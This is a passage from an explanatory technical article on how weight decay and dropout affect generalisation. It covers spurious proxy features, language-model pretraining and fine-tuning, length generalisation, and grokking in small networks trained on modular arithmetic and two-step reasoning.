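With no reversed cases, vanishingly weak dropout minimises w₁² + 4w₂² subject to w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. Let a = w₁ and b = 2w₂ be the contributions of the two features when x₁ = 1. Minimising a² + b² subject to a + b = 1 gives a = b = ½, so w₁ = ½ and w₂ = ¼. The model therefore relies equally on the two features. Its prediction for a reversed case is ½ − ½ = 0, which favours neither class, whereas with the L2 penalty it predicted the wrong class.

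If 2% of cases are reversed, the prediction for them stays above zero at every dropout rate, but it falls from 1 without dropout to 0.26 at p = 0.1 and 0.04 at p = 0.5. Dropout therefore also increases reliance on the proxy, though less harmfully than a strong L2 penalty.

Dropout does better here only because the proxy is the larger feature. If the proxy were half the size of the true feature and always agreed with it in training, a vanishing L2 penalty would give a weight of 0.8 to the true feature and 0.4 to the proxy. The prediction when the proxy is reversed would then be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while dropout would still give 0.

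Splitting weight evenly across features helps more when several of them carry the true signal. With three true features and one proxy, the prediction is ¾ − ¼ = ½ when the proxy reverses. With one true feature and three proxies, it is ¼ − ¾ = −½ when all three proxies reverse. An even split therefore protects a model only if most of the features it relies on remain valid.

For classifiers, the penalty also depends on how often a feature is active. Wager and colleagues show that for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, it is approximately

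½ · p/(1 − p) · Σ_i Σ_j π_i(1 − π_i) x_ij² w_j²

where π_i is the predicted probability for example i. A weight adds nothing to the penalty on examples where its feature is zero, and little where the prediction is confident. Dropout therefore suits rare but informative features. In a simulation with 50 such features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 uninformative ones, dropout was 73% accurate on test examples with an active informative feature, compared with 66% for an L2 penalty. Over all test examples the difference was only 55% to 53%. Nothing in the penalty distinguishes a rare true feature from a rare proxy.

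*Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) proves that dropout gives performance guarantees for data that differ from the training data by multiplicative noise. Dropout removes or enlarges a feature but never reverses its sign, so it trains a model to cope with a missing background, which is easier than coping with one that suggests the wrong label.

### Very large dropout in fine-tuning

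The best evidence that dropout can help out of distribution comes from Zhang and Bottou's *Fine-tuning with Very Large Dropout* (2024). They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet and switched off 90% of the units in the layer just before the output. Each of their four main datasets contains four sub-datasets with the same classes but different kinds of image. PACS, for example, includes photographs and sketches of dogs and elephants. Zhang and Bottou trained on three sub-datasets and tested on the fourth.

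They used a convolutional network, ResNet50, and a vision transformer, ViT-L-16. When they chose the other training settings by in-distribution accuracy, the out-of-distribution accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset | ResNet50, no dropout | ResNet50, 90% dropout | ViT-L-16, no dropout | ViT-L-16, 90% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 78.3 | 80.1 | 78.1 | 79.0 |
| Office Home | 71.4 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
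| PACS | 87.3 | 88.5 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Terra Incognita | 51.0 | 53.9 | 44.4 | 45.8 |
| Average | 72.0 | 74.0 | 70.5 | 71.4 |

The gains are modest, and the results table has no margins of error. But dropout also did better on average than combining the outputs or weights of several models, which reached at most 72.9% with ResNet50 and 70.6% with the transformer. Dropout had lower in-distribution accuracy than the combined outputs, so its gain was not just a result of better in-distribution performance.

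Zhang and Bottou attribute the gain to redundancy. Ordinary training tends to keep a feature only if it reduces the error when all the other features are present. If a bird's beak and feet both identify it, a network that already uses the beak gains little from the feet. When dropout turns off 90% of the units, the beak is usually missing, so the feet become useful. If the beak is then hard to recognise in a new kind of image, the network can still use the feet. The two-feature example fits this account, because dropout acts there on the inputs of a linear model, as it does here on the inputs of the final linear layer.

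Very large dropout can only help a model use features that pretraining has already produced. When Zhang and Bottou trained ResNet50 from scratch on VLCS, the best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 50% lowered accuracy both in and out of distribution. DomainNet has 586,000 images, nearly half as many as ImageNet, and the best dropout rate for fine-tuning on it was about 50%.

Pretraining mattered as much as all the fine-tuning techniques together. Zhang and Bottou compared their ResNet50, pretrained with heavy data augmentation, with one pretrained on the same images by a simpler recipe. The simpler network averaged 72.1% after fine-tuning with large dropout, weight averaging and a higher learning rate for the last layer. Their own network reached 72.0% with plain fine-tuning and 75.1% with the extra techniques.

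Dropout can sometimes leave a network with fewer features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), researchers trained small networks from scratch on a logical task and found that dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to 50%. They suggest that dropout makes the network store each feature redundantly, which leaves less room for others. Wider networks were less affected, so the result is compatible with Zhang and Bottou's, whose large networks already had many features before dropout began.

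Zhang and Bottou also did not test on Waterbirds or any other dataset with a planted proxy. Their results show that redundancy helps with new kinds of image, but not whether dropout would stop a network from using a background that predicts the label correctly 95% of the time.

### More selective regularisers

Several methods from 2025 target particular parts of what a network has learned, instead of shrinking all its weights. *Elastic Representation* (2025) penalises the size of the network's internal representation of each image. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it achieved significantly better worst-group accuracy than ordinary training with weight decay, with little loss of average accuracy. A penalty that was too weak had no effect on the proxy, and one that was too strong overwhelmed the classification loss.

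*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) shows in a simplified model that worst-group error depends on how closely the classifier follows the directions of the proxy and the true feature in the representation. Its penalty targets the proxy's direction. *FairDropout* (2025) reverses the usual timing of dropout. It assigns the memorisation of particular examples to certain units during training and switches those units off when the network is in use.

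Ordinary weight decay can still matter when a network is also trained to ignore irrelevant parts of an image. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) studies this kind of training, using masks to mark those parts. On one dataset, worst-group accuracy for most of the methods depended strongly on the amount of weight decay and hardly at all on how many images had masks. One method with a very strong guidance term was largely unaffected by weight decay. As with group-robust training, the effect of weight decay depended on the rest of the training objective.

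*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) makes a case for using few features, which seems to conflict with the case for redundancy. Suppose the true rule uses only k of n available features, and a learner finds a rule of the same kind that is correct on all m training examples. The paper's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this rule has an error of at most ε on every sufficiently similar shifted distribution, provided that

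m ≥ C · (V + k log n)/(rε) · log(1/(δrε)).

C is a constant, and V measures how flexible the permitted rules are. The number r measures how well the training distribution covers the shifted one, counting only the features that the learned rule or the true rule uses. All other features may change in any way. Halving r at least doubles the number of examples needed, but irrelevant features add little to it because n appears only inside a logarithm.

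Without reversed cases, the training data in the two-feature example never pair x₁ = 1 with x₂ = −2. A rule that uses only the proxy is as sparse as the true rule and fits the data just as well, and the theorem gives no guarantee for reversed cases. If 2% of cases were reversed, a large enough training set would rule out the proxy-only rule, but only if the learned rule had to fit the reversed cases. On Waterbirds, ordinary training with the strong L2 penalty produced a model that misclassified most of the 56 waterbirds on land.

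## Weight decay and dropout in language-model pretraining

The Waterbirds network could memorise its 56 rare images because it processed each one many times. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. It has much less opportunity to memorise examples, because developers often have so much text that the model processes each passage only once. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token, averaged over the text.

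### Why weight decay still matters in a single pass

In a single pass over the training data, every batch of text is new to the model, so the loss on a batch, measured before the model learns from it, estimates the loss on unseen text from the same source. This leaves almost no generalisation gap for a regulariser to close. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, confirmed that the gap was close to zero in language models even without weight decay.

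Weight decay was still useful when D'Angelo and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They used a decay strength λ of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and both runs with weight decay ended with a lower training loss than the run without it. Earlier work by Hoffmann and others had found a similar improvement of about 0.02, meaning the model gave the correct token about 2% more probability. A classical regulariser would instead make the model fit the training data slightly worse but do better on new data.

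Their explanation starts from a simplified version of Adam that moves every weight up or down by the same amount:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · sign(∇L)

Language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network. Multiplying many of the weights by a constant therefore changes the output very little, and what matters is mainly the direction of the weight vector w. A step of fixed size turns a long vector less than a short one, so the effective learning rate is roughly

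η_eff = η/‖w‖.

Without weight decay, the weights grow during training, which lowers the effective learning rate. If they grow to twice the length they would have had with weight decay, a step of the same size changes their direction half as much.

To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained a model without weight decay but adjusted η throughout so that η/‖w‖ matched its value in the runs with λ = 0.1 and 0.3. The loss then followed the same course as in those runs. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) repeated the test on another model with 124 million weights. It also adjusted the learning rate of a run with weight decay to reproduce the loss of a run without it.

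A higher effective learning rate makes training faster but noisier. The noise keeps the loss high until the learning rate falls towards the end of training, when the faster progress becomes visible. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) also reports that weight decay gives a higher loss at first and a lower one at the end. But in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a model with a billion weights trained on 96 billion different tokens gained nothing from weight decay and converged faster without it.

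Weight decay also prevents some numerical failures. Developers save time and memory by storing numbers in the bfloat16 format, which keeps 7 binary digits of a number's fraction instead of the usual 23. In D'Angelo and colleagues' experiments with this format and a learning rate of 0.001, all three runs without weight decay broke down late in training. Adding weight decay prevented this, as did lowering the learning rate, but the lower rate slowed training.

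D'Angelo and colleagues go further and claim that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser, even in image models that process their data many times. They trained image networks with the same weight decay coefficient λ but different initial learning rates. The networks ended with the same training loss and overall weight size but different test errors, so small weights alone cannot explain good generalisation. They conjecture that weight decay helps by keeping training noisy when the learning rate is high.

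### Dropout in a single pass

In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether dropout still helps when there is little overfitting to prevent. They trained two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, to predict the next token. They also trained BERT, which fills in missing words, on 10 billion tokens of web text. They mainly compared training without dropout to training with a dropout probability of 0.3 for Pythia or 0.1 for BERT.

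Models trained without dropout had a lower loss on held-out text. Pythia models trained without dropout also did better on BLiMP, which covers 67 grammatical phenomena and tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. After fine-tuning, BERT models pretrained without dropout were better at answering questions about a passage and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it. In the larger Pythia model, a dropout probability of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3.

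Liu and colleagues also tried to change individual facts that BERT had learned. One editing method worked better on the model trained without dropout, while another worked equally well on both. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, which are harder to change than a single copy. Zhang and Bottou attributed the gains from using dropout when fine-tuning image models to similar redundancy. Liu and colleagues did not set out to test their models under distribution shift, so their results do not show whether redundancy would have helped there.

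One group of researchers recommends omitting dropout from single-pass pretraining, but kept it for fine-tuning, where the model processed the data two or three times. Many recent language models omit dropout, although some large ones still use it, according to *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026).

### When text is scarce and repeated

Regularisation matters more when the same text is repeated. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* also trained models on 1 billion tokens repeated 96 times, the same amount of training as its single pass over 96 billion. With the repeated data, removing weight decay from ordinary next-token models severely worsened their loss on held-out text and their benchmark results.

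Repetition may become more common. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%. They asked how best to train on a fixed amount of text when computation is unlimited, and used 200 million tokens for most of their experiments. With the usual λ of 0.1, too many repetitions or too many weights eventually made the loss on held-out text rise. They then tuned the learning rate, the number of passes and λ together for each model size:

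| Weights in the model | Passes over the text | Learning rate | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 |

The often-quoted finding that the best weight decay coefficient (λ) is 30 times the usual value applies to the two largest models; the best λ for the smallest model is 8 times the usual value. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that receives no loss gradient halves in about 220 steps when λ is 3.2 and in about 6,900 steps when λ is 0.1.

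With this tuning, larger models were consistently better. The loss followed

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of weights in billions. The formula predicts that the loss would approach 3.43 as models grow, compared with 3.75 for the best result without the stronger regularisation. This would raise the typical probability of the correct token from about 2.4% to 3.2%. The curve has three fitted constants and only four data points, so the limit is uncertain. Kim and colleagues also give an estimate that does not depend on it: their standard method would need about 2.1 times as much text to match the tuned model with 1.4 billion weights.

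The paper's headline gain of 9% on three benchmarks of science questions and everyday reasoning compares the best unregularised model with the best ensemble, so it is not due to weight decay alone. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions are combined. Ensembles worked best when each member had about half the weight decay of the best single model and twice as many passes over the training data, so some overfitting in each member was useful. Weight decay did not help when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text.

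Later studies support strong weight decay for repeated text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for overfitting to the usual formula that predicts loss from model size and data. Setting λ to 1.0 reduced the coefficient of this penalty by about 70%. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that the best λ rises with the number of repetitions, reaching 1.6 for a model with only 30 million weights. Small models needed strong decay most, whereas in Kim and colleagues' experiments the best λ rose with model size. Size alone therefore does not determine the right value.

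Dropout may also be worth using again when text is repeated. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposes using no dropout in the first pass over the data and increasing it with each further pass. *No Train No Gain* (2023) describes dropout as known to work for pretraining on repeated data.

### Weight decay and later fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model before people use it, so the model with the lowest pretraining loss may not be the best starting point. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different values of λ and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Plasticity here means how well a model learns a new task from further training. For six reasoning tasks, the best values were:

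| Model | Training tokens per weight | Best λ by pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the λ that gave the best results after fine-tuning was higher than the λ that gave the lowest pretraining loss. For the OLMo-2 model with longer training, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the pretraining loss from 2.61 to 2.71, but the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

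Han and colleagues offer several possible reasons why models pretrained with stronger weight decay gave better results after fine-tuning. With stronger weight decay, a simple linear classifier could more easily read the topic or sentiment of a text from the model's internal representations. The gap between the final model's loss on its training text and on held-out text also shrank. Given the size of the text collections, these models were probably trained in a single pass, so even one pass seems to leave some overfitting. But the experiments do not establish that either change caused the better fine-tuning results.

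The best weight decay strength (λ) was lower with 140 training tokens per parameter than with 20, and Han and colleagues think it may fall further with longer training. For very large models, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than plasticity. Han and colleagues tested how well pretrained models learn a task through further training, not how well they cope with a distribution shift without it.

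Dropout can help after pretraining. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) used dropout while teaching a skill to a pretrained model with 135 million weights. This improved the trade-off between retaining that skill and learning from the next round of fine-tuning.

### Direct tests out of distribution

Kim and colleagues took their held-out text from the same source as their training text, so their lower losses are not evidence of robustness to distribution shift. Few studies seem to have tested either regulariser directly on out-of-distribution text. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, tested both on one kind of shift, texts longer than any in training.

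They trained models with 400 million weights on passages of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. With weight decay, performance on the longer texts peaked within the first 28,000 of 80,000 training steps and then collapsed. Without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps, and the peak was 55% higher on RULER, a set of long-text tasks such as finding a fact hidden in irrelevant text. That model also later lost almost half its peak score. Weight decay may have sped up a decline that longer training causes anyway, which would fit the effective-learning-rate account. The researchers did not test this by matching effective learning rates.

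Dropout helped, provided it was in the right place. In most language models, a normalisation layer comes between dropout and the next layer, and this upsets dropout's usual rescaling. Dropout makes the values more spread out, and normalisation then shrinks them to compensate. The average input to the next layer during training is therefore only c times what it will be in use, where

c ≈ (1 + κ · p/(1 − p))^(−1/2).

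p is the dropout probability, and κ is the ratio of the mean square of the values that dropout acts on to that of the whole input to the normalisation layer. With p = 0.3 and κ = 0.5, c is about 0.91, so the next layer trains on inputs that are on average 9% too small. Applying dropout after normalisation removes this mismatch. Vasylenko and colleagues also designed a variant, VPAD, that corrects most of the remaining difference in spread.

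They then continued training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on passages of about 4,000 tokens. With a dropout probability of 0.3, the RULER scores were:

| Continued training | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Neither regulariser | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 76.1 | 22.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
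| Dropout after normalisation | 74.1 | 50.6 | 40.2 | 25.5 |
| VPAD | 77.8 | 54.3 | 44.1 | 27.4 |

Dropout turned almost complete failure on longer texts into partial success, but lowered scores by 6 to 9 points at the training length. Weight decay made no difference here, so the evidence that it does harm comes from the models trained from scratch. The improvement from dropout applies only to length, so a model that can find a fact in a longer document may still fail on an unfamiliar subject or writing style.

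Weight decay had a better effect in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), which trained very small language-model-style networks on an artificial task that several rules could solve. Without weight decay, 18 of 30 one-layer networks learned a rule that was only about 55% accurate out of distribution, but with weight decay, none did. Two-layer networks also reached high out-of-distribution accuracy more reliably with weight decay.

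## Grokking: weight decay and late generalisation in arithmetic and two-step reasoning

A language model that processes each text only once has little chance to overfit, so weight decay mainly affects how fast it learns. A small network that trains thousands of times on the same few thousand examples can instead show grokking, in which it fits all its training data, fails on held-out data for a long time, and then starts to get the held-out data right without any change to the data or the training procedure.

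In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described late generalisation in small networks trained on tables of simple mathematical operations. The standard example is modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. Modulo 97, 60 + 50 gives 13, because 110 − 97 = 13. The table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. The network trains on some of them, and the researchers test it on the rest. Each number is an arbitrary symbol to the network, so nothing in the input shows that 13 comes after 12.

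In some of these experiments, accuracy on the missing entries rose from chance to 100% long after the network had overfitted. Networks with fewer training entries needed more training before this happened.

### Two ways to fit the table

A network can fit the training entries by memorising each one, which does not help with the missing ones, or by learning to calculate the answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and others worked out the calculation that networks learn for modular addition, which relies on trigonometry. They divide training into three phases: memorisation, formation of the general mechanism, and a clean-up in which the memorised answers disappear.

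The network represents each number as a position on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. In simplified form, it gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where a and b are the numbers to add, p is the modulus and k runs over a few whole numbers, called frequencies. For the correct answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every cosine equals 1 and the score is as high as possible. One frequency may not be enough to separate neighbouring answers. For 60 + 50 modulo 97, the wrong answer 14 gets a cosine of 0.998 with k = 1 but −0.85 with k = 40. With several frequencies, the correct answer stands out clearly.

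According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the general mechanism behind the sudden rise in test accuracy develops slowly throughout the period when accuracy hardly changes. Accuracy jumps when this mechanism is complete and the memorised answers fade.

### Why weight decay favours the general solution

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a network would abandon a solution that already fits its training data perfectly. They use "circuit" to mean an internal mechanism that produces answers. Even at 100% training accuracy, a network can lower its loss by raising the correct answer's score further above the others, but this requires larger weights, which increase the weight decay penalty. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the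 memorising one, the network can lower its total loss, including the penalty, by shifting from the memorising circuit to the general one. Generalisation comes late because the network learns the memorising circuit faster.

Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a small simulation with two fixed lookup tables, a general one that was right on all data and a memorising one that was right only on the training data. The simulation learned how heavily to weight each table. It reproduced grokking when the general table was more efficient but slower to learn. The test loss never fell when the general table was less efficient, and it fell without a delay when both tables were equally quick to learn.

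The memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store each additional example, which the general circuit already gets right. Varma and colleagues checked this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on large parts of the addition table, which made them rely almost entirely on the trigonometric method. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce scores of a given size, while the others did not. Results varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some general ones.

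The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, below which weight decay favours memorising. This size also depends on the network. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that larger models reached near-perfect accuracy with less training data.

### Ungrokking

The theory predicts that a network can lose a general solution if its training set shrinks. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they had learned to add, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below the critical size, accuracy on the other entries fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, which the researchers call ungrokking. They had only removed examples, without adding any new or misleading ones.

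The strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy. This also follows from the theory, in which the relative efficiency of the two circuits determines which one the network ends up using, and the strength of the decay affects only how long this takes.

Near the critical size, the two circuits can coexist. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 entries. At least six ended with partial accuracy on the missing entries, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes over the data before generalising fully.

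In this account, the effects of data and weight decay depend on each other. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, and weight decay pushes the network towards solutions with smaller ones.

### How the strength of the decay affects the delay

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one that studied walking robots) varied the strength of weight decay, λ, over a wide range. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network used for language models, on half of the table for addition modulo 97. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and ten runs for each value of λ. A run counted as having generalised once it got 99% of the held-out entries right.

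| λ | Runs that generalised | Average steps to generalise | Squared weight size after memorising | Squared weight size later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
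| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 |

Every run with λ between 0.1 and 1.0 generalised, and the squared size of the weights fell to between a seventh and an eleventh of its earlier value. This fits the idea that the general solution needs much smaller weights.

Truong and colleagues derive a formula for the delay from the rate at which the weights shrink. Once the network has memorised the training entries, the loss gradient is close to zero and weight decay dominates. Let V be the squared size of the weights, and suppose it shrinks by a fraction γ per step. Going from its value after memorising, V_mem, to the value that the general solution needs, V_post, then takes about

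T ≈ (1/γ) · log(V_mem/V_post)

steps. Since γ is proportional to λ, the delay should be roughly proportional to 1/λ. In another ten runs with λ = 1.0, the formula gave an average delay of 1,251 steps, and the actual average was 1,000.

The measured γ in those runs was 0.0014, which is lower than the 0.002 or so that weight decay alone would produce. The learning rate times λ is 0.001, so weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step and its square by about 0.2%. Truong and colleagues conclude that AdamW speeds up the shrinking, but they compare γ with 0.001, which is the rate for the weights rather than their squares. The loss gradient probably opposes some of the shrinking, because the network still has to fit its training data.

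### Why the raw times do not follow 1/λ exactly

Reducing λ from 1.0 to 0.1 increased the average time to generalise sixfold, from 2,100 to 12,700 steps, although the change in λ alone should make the delay ten times as long. Truong and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to changes in the size of the weights. The logarithm in the formula is 1.94 at λ = 0.1 and 2.28 at λ = 1.0, which reduces the expected factor from 10 to about 8.5.

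Most of the discrepancy has a simpler cause: the times in the table include the steps spent memorising. The paper also lists rescaled delays, which suggest that memorising took about 600 steps at λ = 0.1 and 1,100 at λ = 1.0, leaving delays of about 12,100 and 1,000 steps. These delays differ by a factor of about 12, slightly more than the factor of 10 that 1/λ predicts.

The researchers may also have judged the failed runs at the two lowest values of λ too early, within 15,000 steps. Extending the trend from the successful runs gives a delay of around 120,000 steps at λ = 0.01 and over a million at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.01 the weights had already begun to shrink, so these networks might have generalised later.

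At λ = 5.0, weight decay seems to have been too strong for the network even to memorise its training entries. At λ = 2.0, three runs generalised very late, although their weights were about the same size before and after. The formula predicts almost no delay in that case. Unless these runs spent most of their time memorising, they contradict the paper's claim that a delay requires a difference in weight size.

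The effect of the learning rate fits the formula less well. Cutting the rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 should have multiplied the time by ten, but the average time rose 57-fold, from 1,760 to 100,350 steps. The optimiser mattered too. With plain gradient descent at λ = 1.0, the weights shrank almost to zero before the network had memorised anything, and none of the runs generalised.

A much larger experiment supports the general pattern. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (*A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, 2026) trained networks on modular addition with 84 × 90 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The time to generalise was inversely proportional to the product of these two values, and a smaller grid of transformers showed the same scaling. Their theory also predicts that as weight decay increases, networks first fail to generalise and then, at higher values, fail to fit their training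 data at all.

### Grokking with two weights

Grokking does not require a deep network. For example, a model might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ when the true rule is y = x₁. Its only training example is x = (1, 0) with y = 1, and its weights start at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ comes within about 1% of 1 in 44 steps, and the training error is then close to zero. But predictions for new inputs with a nonzero x₂ are badly wrong, because w₂ is still about 5.

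The training example gives no information about w₂, so only weight decay changes it. With λ = 0.001, w₂ shrinks by 0.01% per step and takes about 46,000 steps to fall from 5 to 0.05. With λ = 0.1, this takes about 460 steps, but the penalty also holds w₁ at 0.91 instead of 1. If w₂ starts at zero, there is no delay.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, shows that the same mechanism operates in linear models with many weights. Some changes to the weights alter predictions on new data without altering any on the training data. Only weight decay moves the weights in those directions, so the delay before generalisation is proportional to 1/λ when the decay is weak. In a network trained on modular addition, Kim found that the measured delay was almost exactly proportional to the predicted value.

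Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty of strength λ. Let t₁ be the last step at which the training error is above some small ε, and t₂ the first step at which the error on new data falls below a chosen level c. With enough data and enough features, the gap t₂ − t₁ can be made arbitrarily long by making λ small enough. They also show how tuning can shorten or remove the delay. Their experiments with two-layer networks followed the same pattern, although the proof covers only linear models.

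Xu and colleagues conclude that grokking results from particular training conditions and is not an inherent failure of deep learning. Experiments outside arithmetic support this. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and needed an unusual setup. Varma and colleagues say that setup used very large starting weights, much like starting w₂ at 5.

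In the two-weight model, weight decay helps only because the true rule does not use x₂. If the true rule were y = x₁ + x₂, shrinking w₂ to zero would leave the model wrong on new inputs, however long it trained. Late generalisation therefore depends on whether the intended rule is the one that needs small weights. On Waterbirds, where the background was probably easier to use than the bird, strong weight decay made models from ordinary training do worse on the rare groups.

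### Late generalisation without weight decay

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because networks sometimes grok without it, as they did in some of Power and colleagues' original experiments. Grokking is then slower and often much harder to produce. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar bias towards efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to it.

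*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) gives a simple model in which late generalisation can occur without weight decay. Each input contains one informative feature, equal to εy, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and ε is small. The other features are random noise. With enough noise features, a classifier can label most training examples correctly by using accidental patterns in the noise. It also learns the informative feature, but slowly because ε is small. Test accuracy improves only once that feature outweighs the noise.

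Here too, too much weight decay does harm. The best possible contribution of the informative feature to the prediction is

θ* = max(0, 1 − λ/(εq)),

where q measures how much of the labels the noise features leave unexplained in the training data. In one experiment, with 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, setting λ to 0.001 reduced θ* to about zero, and the model failed to reach 95% test accuracy. With ε = 0.1, the same amount of decay was harmless. As in the two-feature example for Waterbirds, a strong penalty works against a feature with small values, even one that determines the label perfectly.

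### Collapse after very long training

Generalisation that arrives late can disappear again. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a three-layer network on some of the MNIST digits without weight decay. Test accuracy began to rise after about 100,000 steps and peaked at around a million. By 10 million steps it had fallen to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. Guessing among ten digits would give only 10%, although Prakash and Martin describe the fall as a collapse to chance.

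They call the collapse anti-grokking and also report it in a transformer trained on modular addition. Anti-grokking differs from ungrokking in that the training set stays the same. Adding weight decay to the digit network reduced the drop in accuracy.

Prakash and Martin randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which should have destroyed any structure, and compared the results with typical random matrices. During the collapse, the shuffled matrices contained abnormally strong components. This test needs neither training nor test data, so engineers might be able to use it as a warning of collapse when they have no held-out examples.

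Truong and colleagues followed five of their modular-addition runs for 5,000 steps after the networks had generalised and found no sign of a reversal. That is far too few steps to rule out a collapse after millions, although their networks had strong weight decay.

### New entries in a familiar table

When a network trains on a random half of an addition table, the held-out entries are in-distribution. Training covers every number with about half of its possible partners, and the test uses the same numbers in new pairs, with the same operation. Grokking in modular addition therefore closes the generalisation gap but is not evidence of robustness to distribution shift.

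In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on artificial facts and asked them to combine two facts without writing down the intermediate step. They tested two kinds of task, composition and comparison. In a composition task, the first fact identifies the person or thing that the second fact is about. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. In a comparison task, the network has to compare a property of two people or things, such as their ages.

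For composition, the researchers generated 2,000 entities, each with 20 randomly chosen relations to other entities. This gave 40,000 basic facts, all of which appeared in training. They set aside 5% of these facts and formed two-step training examples only from the other 95%. They could then run two tests:

- The in-distribution test used new combinations of facts that had appeared in other two-step examples.
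- The out-of-distribution test used combinations of the reserved facts, which the network had learned only on their own.

The network had eight layers and was trained using AdamW with a weight decay coefficient (λ) of 0.1. After about 14,000 steps, it had fitted more than 99% of the training data, but its accuracy on the in-distribution test was at most 9.2%. That accuracy kept rising and approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. On the out-of-distribution test, the network showed no sign of generalising even after 2 million steps.

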